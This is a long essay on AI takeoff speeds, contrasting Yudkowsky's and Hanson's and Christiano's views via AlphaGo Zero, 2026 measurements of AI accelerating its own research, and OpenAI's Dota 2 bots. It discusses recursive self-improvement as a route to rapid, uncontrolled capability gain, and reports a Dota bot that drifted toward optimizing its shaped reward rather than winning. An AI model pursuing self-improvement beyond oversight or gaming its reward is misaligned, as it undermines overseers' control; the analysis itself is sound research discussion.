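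Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind could not have got so far ahead of other laboratories if AI needed components from a whole market of suppliers. He thought that if others couldn't build AlphaGo Zero, they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both. DeepMind's lead is the weakest of the four premises. Researchers at Microsoft had developed the type of network that AlphaGo Zero used, and Monte Carlo tree search came out of earlier work on Go programs. The lead also didn't last, since ELF OpenGo and KataGo were superhuman too by 2019.

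The last premise is about speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that in two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond human level. This is true of games played on equal terms, but programs had been improving since long before that. In 1998, a strong amateur could give a leading program a head start of 29 stones and still win. By 2013, a program could beat a professional with a four-stone head start. AlphaGo made up those last four stones in about two and a half years, and within another two years AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than any human.

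Chess programs took longer than Go programs to make the same progress. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Programs for both games improved gradually for a long time, but Go programs improved much faster at the end.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He replied that people also had all the rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. To rule out fast gains elsewhere, he argued, a skeptic would have to assume that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn even for a fast thinker, that people have gathered these facts over centuries, and that an AI could not absorb them quickly from people, although people learn them from each other. He called this a "world-wrecking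 assumption", because the world ends if it is false, and wanted skeptics to state it openly and look for evidence against it.

The comparison between three days and several centuries leaves out the amount of practice, since AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in those three days. Practice can be compressed like this only if the task can run faster than real time, which a chemistry experiment or a sales campaign can't do without an accurate simulator.

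Yudkowsky took up a similar point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had argued that all intelligence is specialized and depends on its environment. Yudkowsky answered that human civilization also "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since nobody learned from aliens. That's true, but people also learned from the world, where a badly designed bridge falls down even if its builders believe it is sound. That kind of feedback takes years, while a Go program learns who won almost instantly.

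Yudkowsky argued that if progress had to be slow and depend on a large market of suppliers, progress in Go should not have looked the way it did. He didn't claim that AlphaGo Zero was a general intelligence, or that it had improved itself in the sense under debate. He added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of the gains, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

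### Hanson's replies

Hanson had already answered a version of this argument after the first AlphaGo. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a Go program is like a single product of a single firm, which a small team working in secret can sometimes improve a great deal. A nation's economy combines the work of many teams, so any one innovation matters much less and growth is steadier. Hanson thought a general AI would be more like a nation, because it would have to do nearly all the mental tasks that matter to an economy.

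Hanson replied to the 2017 argument by saying that AlphaGo Zero was a good new tool, but that many tools like it already existed. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression makes better predictions than people in many fields. These tools are simple and work on many problems, yet they have not brought general AI close. Most real software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the main difficulty. Hanson argued that the architecture of such a system matters less than all its details. Finding one more simple tool is therefore weak evidence that simple tools will be enough for general AI.

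Readers who sided with Yudkowsky reasonably replied that AlphaGo Zero had replaced complicated parts that earlier programs needed, rather than just adding another tool. If new methods kept replacing what people used to build by hand, AI could become more general without becoming more complex. One reader who leaned toward Hanson agreed that such a long-run trend would support Yudkowsky, but thought AlphaGo Zero was only a single data point. Another reader distinguished the trained network, which plays one game, from the training setup, which can learn many. AlphaZero soon confirmed that the setup was general by learning three games, with a separately trained network for each.

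The evidence since then favors Yudkowsky on this point. Language models use one broad type of network and one basic training method for a huge range of tasks. In 2021, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed in order to generalize, and how quickly they improved with more computing. Hanson still thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. That now looks much too long, given how much of the work in AI research is already done by AI systems.

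Hanson's request for data on lumpiness still makes sense. He asked believers in foom to collect data on software projects and show that AI has larger and more general jumps than other software. A commenter on the same post offered one case from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that beat the human champions had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development, with a couple of changes worth 80 points each, a few worth 25 to 35, and many smaller ones. AlphaGo Zero's progress was much lumpier, with two changes worth 600 points each, but KataGo's later compute savings came from several modest improvements that multiplied together.

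AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists ten events across technology that each advanced some measure of performance by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, among them the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps are therefore rare, but they do happen. The group also argued that if AI had made only one recent jump across many areas, that jump would not clearly make jumps elsewhere much more likely. Hanson made a similar point in 2019, saying that AlphaGo was a lump, but no bigger than the lumps computing had produced over the previous 70 years.

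### Christiano's case for continuous progress

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

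In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. On this view, a very capable AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over those four years, several times the usual rate.

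Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of what a human brain has but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo, which added little to the techniques that had gradually led up to it but still broke the trend in Go playing strength.

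In the 2018 essay, Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build rockets, and that abilities not under selection can change abruptly. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky found this reply insufficient because evolution, whatever it was selecting for, had still found a small design change that turned out to be useful almost everywhere. He concluded that such changes must exist.

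Part of the debate was about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. It descends from AlphaZero through MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules. By one estimate, EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much experience as the most efficient version of MuZero. Yudkowsky initially thought this might flatly contradict Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning Atari from so little play, and that a fourfold gain one year, twofold the next and then fourfold again would not be very surprising.

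Christiano argues that a giant leap is unlikely when many people are already making steady progress on a problem, and that many people usually work on problems worth a lot of money. Go had neither large budgets nor large teams before DeepMind entered the field. He can therefore accept AlphaGo's jump without changing his forecast for general AI, which he expected to attract far more investment than language models had in 2021.

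This distinction is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from games about whether Christiano is right. He agreed that his view depends on the most important advances coming from mainstream AI research. A clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge that view, he said, if it led to a big practical application. Yudkowsky thought the decisive work could well come from a neglected line of research, as it sometimes had before.

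Yudkowsky's position had also shifted. He had once expected fast gains to come mainly from AI improving itself, but by 2021 he thought simply scaling up could produce them well before self-improvement did. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would spend some time at impressive but not superintelligent levels before any foom began, which brought him somewhat closer to Christiano on that point.

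### Amplification and distillation

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the system's training as alternating between two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification uses a fast but weak policy many times to reach a better decision than it could in one run. Distillation trains the policy to produce that better decision directly. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search is the amplification step, and the network then learns to predict the outcome of the search.

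The same description fits tasks other than Go. The weak policy might be a system that answers questions, and amplification might mean splitting a hard question into easier ones, answering each separately and combining the answers. Christiano hoped this would help with alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures what people care about, and nobody knows how to write one. If the amplifying step made a system smarter without changing its goals, repeating it many times could produce a system that was both powerful and safe.

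Readers raised two problems that also bear on takeoff. First, a system that splits up questions about the world may make errors that reinforce each other, because it lacks a signal that Go provides. Even a simulated game between two terrible players ends with a winner, which ties the network's estimates to actual results. Second, training a network to imitate the amplified decisions may not preserve the system's aims, even if the amplification did. Christiano's generalization therefore needs a method of improving on the system's current answers outside games. With such a method, a loop like AlphaGo Zero's can run. The later work on language models is largely about finding one.

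### Two different loops

Yudkowsky distinguished self-play from AI self-improvement in the sense of the foom debate, though people often treat them as the same. In his reply to Chollet, he noted that Go programs had improved very quickly without anything like an AI that redesigns AI.

The difference is in what changes from one round to the next. Let θ(n) stand for the network's weights after round n, and L for the learning algorithm, including the search, the type of network and the way it is trained. Self-play then looks like this:

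θ(n+1) = L(θ(n))

The learning algorithm L is the same in every round. AlphaGo Zero became far better at Go, but no better at designing Go programs. In recursive self-improvement, the system also changes L, and a better L may help it find the next improvement.

For the Go programs, people did this second job. AlphaGo's developers moved the search into training, and Wu later greatly reduced the computation that training required. Each of these steps took months or years of human research, while the self-play runs took days or weeks. The three-day figure therefore measures the speed of the inner loop after people had completed an iteration of the outer one.

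A loop with a fixed algorithm tends to level off, as AlphaZero's did in chess after it passed Stockfish. Whether the outer loop would too depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

Suppose an improvement of size 1 speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of size k, which produces one of size k², and so on. If k is 0.5, the total approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that means k is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the further improvements would add only 11% to 25% to the original one.

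The estimate depends on poor data. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The value of k can also change as AI systems take over more of the work.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI systems can do the outer loop's work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

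In the other experiment, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents worked on two research questions whose answers had not been published. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. Agents do much better when success is easy to check, as it is in Go, and many benchmarks of AI research consist of such tasks. Choosing a good question and judging whether a result means anything are harder to score.

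However, AI can speed up research without working alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, and people remained central to the research.

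Anthropic's AI model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August and had some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These are Anthropic's own measurements, and leading a task is a looser standard than completing it unaided.

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risk and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

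METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without help from AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

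Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress only doubled. Some of the difference may come from optimism, since METR relied on informal polls and interviews, and some from work that AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. But METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

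So the outer loop is running, with people still in it. A company that doubles its pace over a year fits Christiano's picture of continuous acceleration better than it fits a sudden leap by an obscure project, but it also fits the early part of a foom. If k is rising, we can't tell from a year of smooth data whether it will stop below 1.

### What other self-play systems can test

None of the game-playing systems of 2017 to 2019 redesigned its own learning algorithm, so they can't show how strong that outer loop is. But the later systems can be used to test the premises of Yudkowsky's argument about AlphaGo Zero, because they played Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which are much messier than Go. In both, players see only part of the map, act thousands of times before the game ends, and choose from an enormous number of possible actions.

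If a simple general method is enough, it should work in such games without many additions. Every script, shaped reward or special-purpose component the developers had to add supports Hanson's position, and so does any human knowledge the program needed. AlphaGo Zero didn't need recorded human games, but it could use the rules of Go to search ahead. A program that can't do this may need human examples to start from.

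Speed is harder to judge from a single number. A fair figure would include the computing used, the failed runs, and the changes people made along the way, since a system that its developers keep repairing improves partly at human speed. Another test is whether what a system learns by playing a game helps it with other tasks. AlphaZero had to start again from random weights for each new game, and a general AI that had to do the same for every new job would be much closer to Hanson's toolbox than to Yudkowsky's foom.

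## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, 2017 to 2019

Dota 2 is a team video game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes toward the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and creeps, and they spend the gold on items. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

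OpenAI built two systems for Dota 2. The first played one-on-one and beat top professionals in August 2017. The second, OpenAI Five, played the team game and beat the world champions in April 2019. Unlike the original AlphaGo, neither used tree search or started by imitating people, but their developers helped them in other ways.

### The one-on-one bot

In the one-on-one game, each player controls one hero and wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results by date. It uses Dota 2's matchmaking ratings, on which 15% of players are below 1,500, 58% are below 3,000, and 99.99% are below 7,500.

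| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Tester rated 1,500 | Tester reported improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Tester rated 1,500 | Bot won |
| June 30 | Tester rated 3,000 | Bot won most games |
| July 8 | Semi-professional rated 7,500 | Bot barely won its first game |
| August 7 | Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C, current or former professionals | Bot won 3–0, 2–1 and 3–0 |
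| August 9 | Arteezy, a top professional rated 10,000 | Bot won 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, the top one-on-one player | Bot won 6–0 |
| August 11 | Dendi, a former world champion | Bot won 2–0 |

The bot went from beating a weak player to beating the best one-on-one player in about ten weeks. OpenAI's first announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), called it undefeated against top professionals that week. This is true of matches but not of individual games, since Pajkatt won one game and Sumail went 2–1 against the previous day's version.

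OpenAI's chart of the bot's rating over these months is close to a straight line, which on a scale like Elo means that the odds of beating any fixed earlier version grew exponentially. OpenAI attributed the rise to new features, better algorithms and more computing, so the gain over these ten weeks, unlike AlphaGo Zero's over three days, came partly from the team's changes to the method.

Some of the changes put knowledge of the game into training. The developers wrote a few dozen sets of items that the bot could buy and chose one for matches. They also trained the opening separately, with its own reward for creep blocking, in which a good player walks in front of the creeps to slow them down before the opponents meet.

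OpenAI described the final week as self-play combined with small amounts of "coaching". Pajkatt beat the bot on August 7 by buying an early magic wand, an item that gains charges when the enemy casts spells and can then restore health. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. The developers added the wand to the list of purchases only after this loss, and self-play then gave the bot practice against it.

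According to OpenAI (2018), its first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted bots but became confused against people. The developers began to vary the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent started beating people. When one test player kept beating a later version, the developers increased the variation and the player began to lose.

OpenAI published few technical details at first. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan guessed that the bot could play only one hero, against that same hero, that it read exact positions and health from the game's programming interface, and that it learned from a shaped reward. OpenAI soon confirmed the last two guesses. Irpan also expected one-on-one tactics to be much easier for reinforcement learning than the strategy of the full game.

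### How OpenAI Five learned

A team game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times a second, so a game has about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that at each step OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values describing the game and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

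The network has about 159 million weights, most of them in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. The network needs this memory because much of the map is hidden. Five copies of the network control the five heroes, and each copy produces both a policy and a value function.

OpenAI trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. PPO compares the reward that followed an action with what the value function had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. If r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

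min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where clip(r) is r confined to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the policy gave a retreat a probability of 10%, the value function predicted a reward of 0.2, and the hero actually earned 0.5. The advantage is 0.3, so training makes the retreat more likely. Once its probability reaches 12%, r is 1.2, and a further increase no longer improves the score.

PPO learns only from the consequences of actions that the policy tried, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from moves that its search had found to be better than the network's first choice. PPO needs a huge number of these actions, and OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months. The method also used this experience inefficiently. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and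 that using it eight times might prevent the bot from becoming competent at all.

Before the project, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere generally believed that such long games would require hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets subgoals and another carries them out. Long games are difficult because a good decision may bring a reward only many minutes later. PPO discounts future rewards by a factor γ for every step of delay, and OpenAI raised γ during training to 1 − 1/6300. This corresponds to a time horizon of 6300 steps of 0.133 seconds each, or about 14 minutes. A reward that far in the future still counts for about 37% of its value.

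This was enough without subgoals. When the developers continued training a skilled version with different horizons, the longer ones gave better results, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tested. OpenAI concluded that scale had been the main thing missing. That supports Yudkowsky's view that simple, general methods can go further than experts expect. It is better evidence than AlphaGo Zero because Dota 2 offers no way to search ahead through exact rules.

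To keep the bot from forgetting how to beat older strategies, it played 80% of its training games against the current version and 20% against past ones. Each past version i had a quality score q(i), and the chance of choosing it, p(i), was proportional to e^q(i). When the current version beat it, the score changed as follows, with N the number of past versions:

q(i) ← q(i) − 0.01 / (N × p(i))

When the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p(i) made the correction larger for versions the bot rarely met. If all versions started with equal scores and the other scores did not change, about 50 defeats would halve a version's chance of being chosen. Old versions that the bot always beat therefore dropped out, while those that could still win remained.

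The method resembles Brown's fictitious play, but OpenAI fielded the newest policy and not the mixture of all past ones, so Robinson's guarantee does not apply. The past versions also came from a single line of training. (AlphaStar's league training later added separate agents whose task was to find weaknesses.)

### What people supplied

In 2017, OpenAI named imitating human players as one place to start on the team game, and it had downloaded 5.8 million expert games to do so. But OpenAI Five learned without those games. Its training used records of human games only when the developers varied the heroes' purchases, drawing the replacement items from those that people usually buy.

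The developers contributed much more through the shaped reward, which they wrote at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed little afterward. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying a tower between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying a barracks 6, while a hero's death subtracted 1. Gold, experience and health also earned small rewards. Each team's reward was reduced by the other team's average, so the two teams could not both gain at once.

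These reward values could have led the bot to destroy buildings instead of trying to win, but the intermediate rewards shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play. Forty minutes into a game, a barracks was worth 6 × 0.6⁴, or 0.78 points, while a win was still worth 5.

A setting called team spirit, written τ, determined how much the heroes shared. A hero with an individual reward of ρ received

(1 − τ) × ρ + τ × (the team's average reward)

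If one hero earned 1 point and the others nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gave that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. Training began with a low team spirit, so that each hero could learn which of its own actions earned rewards, and ended with a team spirit of 1, which gave all five heroes the same reward.

OpenAI ran two experiments to test how much the shaped reward mattered. A one-on-one bot trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly but still reached a semi-professional level. In a small-scale version of the team game, a bot trained this way reached a rating of 155, well above the roughly 105 of a scripted bot that could beat beginners. It coordinated fights late in the game but played the beginning less well. The shaped reward therefore sped up learning considerably, but much of the game could be learned without it. Nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it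 is unknown whether training only on wins and losses would have produced a world-class team.

Throughout, scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and improved abilities, which items a hero kept ready for use, and how the courier, a unit that delivers purchases, moved. Berner and colleagues believe that a bot that learned to make these decisions itself could have become stronger, but they had no need to replace the scripts once their bot was superhuman.

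OpenAI Five also played a reduced game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for all 117. A small experiment suggested that training with 80 heroes would slow early learning by only about 20%. But when the developers trained the skilled bot with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, its play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players, and OpenAI did not have time to find out why. The small experiment apparently did not predict how hard it would be to add heroes at a high level of skill.

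People and bots received the same information in different forms. A person has to move the view around the map and click on units, while the bot got every visible value at once. It could also calculate the exact range of its attacks, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*. The bot's average reaction time was about 80 milliseconds in June 2018, and OpenAI raised it to 200 that summer without seeing a change in how well it played. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a person in laboratory tests.

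Until August 2018, OpenAI Five played under a restriction that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier, which could bring a constant supply of healing items. This affected the bot's style more than its developers had intended. Its heroes never had to go home to recover, so it learned to attack relentlessly. Many spectators felt they were not watching real Dota, and OpenAI switched to the normal single courier six days before the bot's matches at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the bot lost both matches after having a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. OpenAI did not think the courier change caused the losses.

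### Surgery

OpenAI changed the bot or the game about every two weeks. The developers added observations, let the network make decisions that scripts had been making, and enlarged the network, while Valve kept publishing new versions of Dota 2. OpenAI switched to one of these versions eight days before the match against the world champions. A changed network normally has to restart training from random weights, and training to a high level took months.

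The team therefore developed a technique it called surgery, which carries a trained network over to a changed design without loss of skill. Where possible, the new network should choose actions with exactly the same probabilities as the old one. In symbols, for every state of the game s,

π_new(E_new(s)) = π_old(E_old(s))

where π is the policy and E is the code that turns the state of the game into input for the network.

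Suppose one unit of the network computes 2 × health + 3 × mana (the resource heroes spend on spells), and the developers add a third input, the time until new creeps appear. Surgery gives the new input a weight of 0, so the unit's output stays the same. If the information is useful, training then moves the weight away from 0.

When the developers added units inside the network, they gave them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0. The random weights made the units differ, because units with the same weights would have received the same corrections and remained copies of each other. The outgoing weights of 0 kept the new units from affecting the rest of the network at first.

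The team could not always preserve the bot's behavior exactly when it changed the network. When it doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, every unit fed back into all the others, and weights of 0 would have left the new units identical. The team used small random weights, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the bot's rating. It also learned to introduce new actions in a few games at first and then in more. When the network first took control of buyback, which spends gold to revive a dead hero, it used the action worse than the script had, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to games full of bad buybacks.

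OpenAI (2018) gives an example of surgery used to fix a flaw. The network used the same output to decide where to walk and where to place a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. It often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. The developers split the output into two copies that started with the same weights and could then develop separately.

At first, people worked out by hand which weights to keep. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs affect which weights. In a test that added 12 features for each hero, their method transferred 98.7% of the old network's weights. They estimate that retraining after each of the 20 major surgeries, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues point out that the team would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

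### Ten months, then two

OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One is the work done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| System | Date | Petaflop/s-days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one bot | August 2017 | 8 | Beat top professionals |
| OpenAI Five | June 2018 | 11 | Beat amateur teams |
| OpenAI Five | August 5, 2018 | 35 | Beat a team of strong players, most of them former professionals, 2–1 |
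| OpenAI Five | April 13, 2019 | 770 | Beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 |
| Rerun | July 2019 | 150 | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

The figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of training. Most of the rest went to playing the games and running the network during play. The figures also exclude failed experiments and everything before the last restart.

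The last row comes from a second training run, which the developers called Rerun. After the match against OG, they trained the finished design from random weights, without surgery and with a simpler schedule for the training settings. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute, and it produced a clearly stronger bot than the original ten months of training had. Surgery evidently limited the original network, which had leveled off below what the same design could reach from a fresh start.

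OpenAI's TrueSkill ratings, like Elo, predict results from differences. Random play has a rating of 0, and the version that beat OG has 254. A gap of 8.3 points means that the better side wins about 80% of games, and a gap of 10 means about 85%. Both figures fit

chance of winning = Φ(gap / 9.9)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. For a gap of 13 points, 13/9.9 is 1.31, and Φ(1.31) is about 91%. Applied to the ratings that Berner and colleagues report for Rerun, the formula gives the last column below.

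| Days of training | TrueSkill | Points per day | Later version's expected wins against the earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | 0 to 210 | 16 | Practically 100% |
| 13 to 20 | 210 to 232 | 3.1 | 99% |
| 20 to 33 | 232 to 245 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 33 to 42 | 245 to 258 | 1.4 | 91% |

This curve rises steeply for two weeks and then looks almost flat. The last 13 points are only 5% of its height, but a version with a 13-point lead over another beats it in nine games out of ten, which would be a lead of about 400 points in Elo. A 98% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. Early points are easier to gain because a bot can beat bad opponents in many ways. Rerun was still making significant progress on day 33, despite the flattening curve, and it kept improving after day 42.

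However, the ratings favor versions that had trained in the final edition of the game, because OpenAI used that edition to compare all versions. This inflates the original run's progress, including the April 2019 version's 99.9% win rate against the version that had lost at The International. Rerun is a cleaner case because its environment never changed.

Rerun's two months of training do not include the design work, since the project had produced its first results more than two years before Rerun finished. More hardware would have shortened the training, but less than proportionally. Early in training, using eight times as much data per update, with a matching increase in computing power, made learning about 2.5 times as fast.

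### Behavior the team did not expect

On August 9, 2017, a few hours before the match against Arteezy, the newest one-on-one bot kept losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. The developers thought they might have to go back to an older version, but then noticed that the rest of its play was excellent. In that wave, the bot was luring its opponents, other copies of itself, into attacking too eagerly. Further self-play later taught it to counter the trick. In the meantime, the team used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new one after that, and finished this combination 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived.

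The developers could see the lost health in their tests, but they could not tell from the numbers whether it was a trap or a defect, so they had to watch whole games.

A day later, Sumail pointed out that the bot cast razes, its hero's damaging spells, from places the opponent could not see. A magic wand gains a charge only when its owner can see the spell, so a hidden spell denies the opponent some healing. The bot had learned to use this rule, which its developers did not know about until Sumail explained it.

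The one-on-one bot had learned creep blocking with a special reward. A team member later left a two-on-two bot training during a vacation and was surprised to find that it had learned the technique without one, so at least this piece of human help had been unnecessary.

OpenAI Five also arrived at strategies that professionals had only recently adopted. For example, it gave up its own most easily defended lane to control the enemy's. The commentator and former professional Blitz said he had needed eight years of play, and advice from a leading team, to learn this. OpenAI Five differed from human players in giving early gold and experience to supporting heroes, who usually go without, and in moving heroes between lanes much more often. It also played tolerably well alongside humans, although its teammates in training had always been copies of itself. OpenAI had assumed that playing with humans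 would need separate training.

The bots also discovered some poor strategies. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came. This brought quick rewards but left the gold in the other two lanes to the enemy. A single hero that leaves the group will usually do worse, so gradual improvement does not easily break the habit. The developers assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalized them for leaving. A later test showed little benefit from this, so the bots might have dropped the habit without it.

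During work on Rerun, the bots' rewards and rating fell as they began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies and can then be picked up by anyone. When the developers banned the item, the rating kept rising. They suspect that a valuable item changing hands made rewards too erratic for the value function to learn. The original run did not have this problem, perhaps because the item was introduced after team spirit had reached 1. The order in which the developers introduced parts of the game could therefore determine whether training succeeded, which they learned only by training a second time.

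The developers once tried varying team spirit from game to game, and they gave the network a set of learned values to indicate the current setting. They soon dropped the idea, but surgery could not remove parts of a network, so one set of 128 values remained as a constant input. While examining a failed surgery, a team member replaced all 128 values with zero, and the changed bot beat the unchanged one in about 55% of games. Random changes to the same values made the bot worse.

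Berner and colleagues don't know why zero should be special. They believe training didn't find the improvement because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same. If so, the bot had become good at something slightly different from winning, and months of training could not correct this because the reward did not reflect the difference.

### What the team could measure

Throughout training, dedicated computers downloaded the newest version of the bot and had it play against 83 reference bots of known strength. They produced a new rating about every two hours, based on 750 games. These ratings were good for catching sudden damage to the bot. If the rating fell while the team was introducing a new action, the team went back to the earlier version and tried again more slowly. These reverts and restarts are partly why 180 days of training took ten months.

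The rating was less useful for revealing faults that had been there from the start. In June 2018, after the bot had beaten amateur teams, OpenAI fixed several bugs in the training code. One of them gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, which should help them win. Training with the corrected code produced a better bot. The rising rating had shown that the bot was improving, but not that it could have improved faster. Most of the reference bots were also earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so they were unlikely to use tactics it had never faced.

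The developers used probes, small networks that read predictions about the game out of OpenAI Five's internal state. The earliest, from June 2018, estimated the chance of winning. The developers also used it to choose heroes for OpenAI Five, by calculating the estimate for every possible pairing of teams and searching for the best choices.

In the match on August 5, 2018, the estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning the first game was 95% after the teams selected their heroes, although human observers thought the teams were about even. OpenAI Five won in under 22 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five. The estimate was 2.9%, and OpenAI Five lost. Two games are too few to show much about how accurate such estimates are. The probe had also learned from games between copies of the bot, so it estimated the chance of beating an opponent that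 plays the same way rather than the chance of beating people.

Researchers also probed the network for plans. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict from the LSTM's state which enemy buildings a hero would soon help destroy. The target for an event T steps ahead was γ^T, with γ = 1 − 1/900. This was about 0.78 for a building that would fall in 30 seconds and about 0.47 for one that would fall in 90 seconds.

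Training used 34-second slices, so the event often came after the slice ended. In that case, the probe's own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted by γ at each step, served as the target for earlier moments. This let information about an event spread backward from slice to slice. For example, if the prediction was 0.6 at the end of a slice, the target 256 steps earlier, at the start, was 0.6 × γ²⁵⁶, or 0.45.

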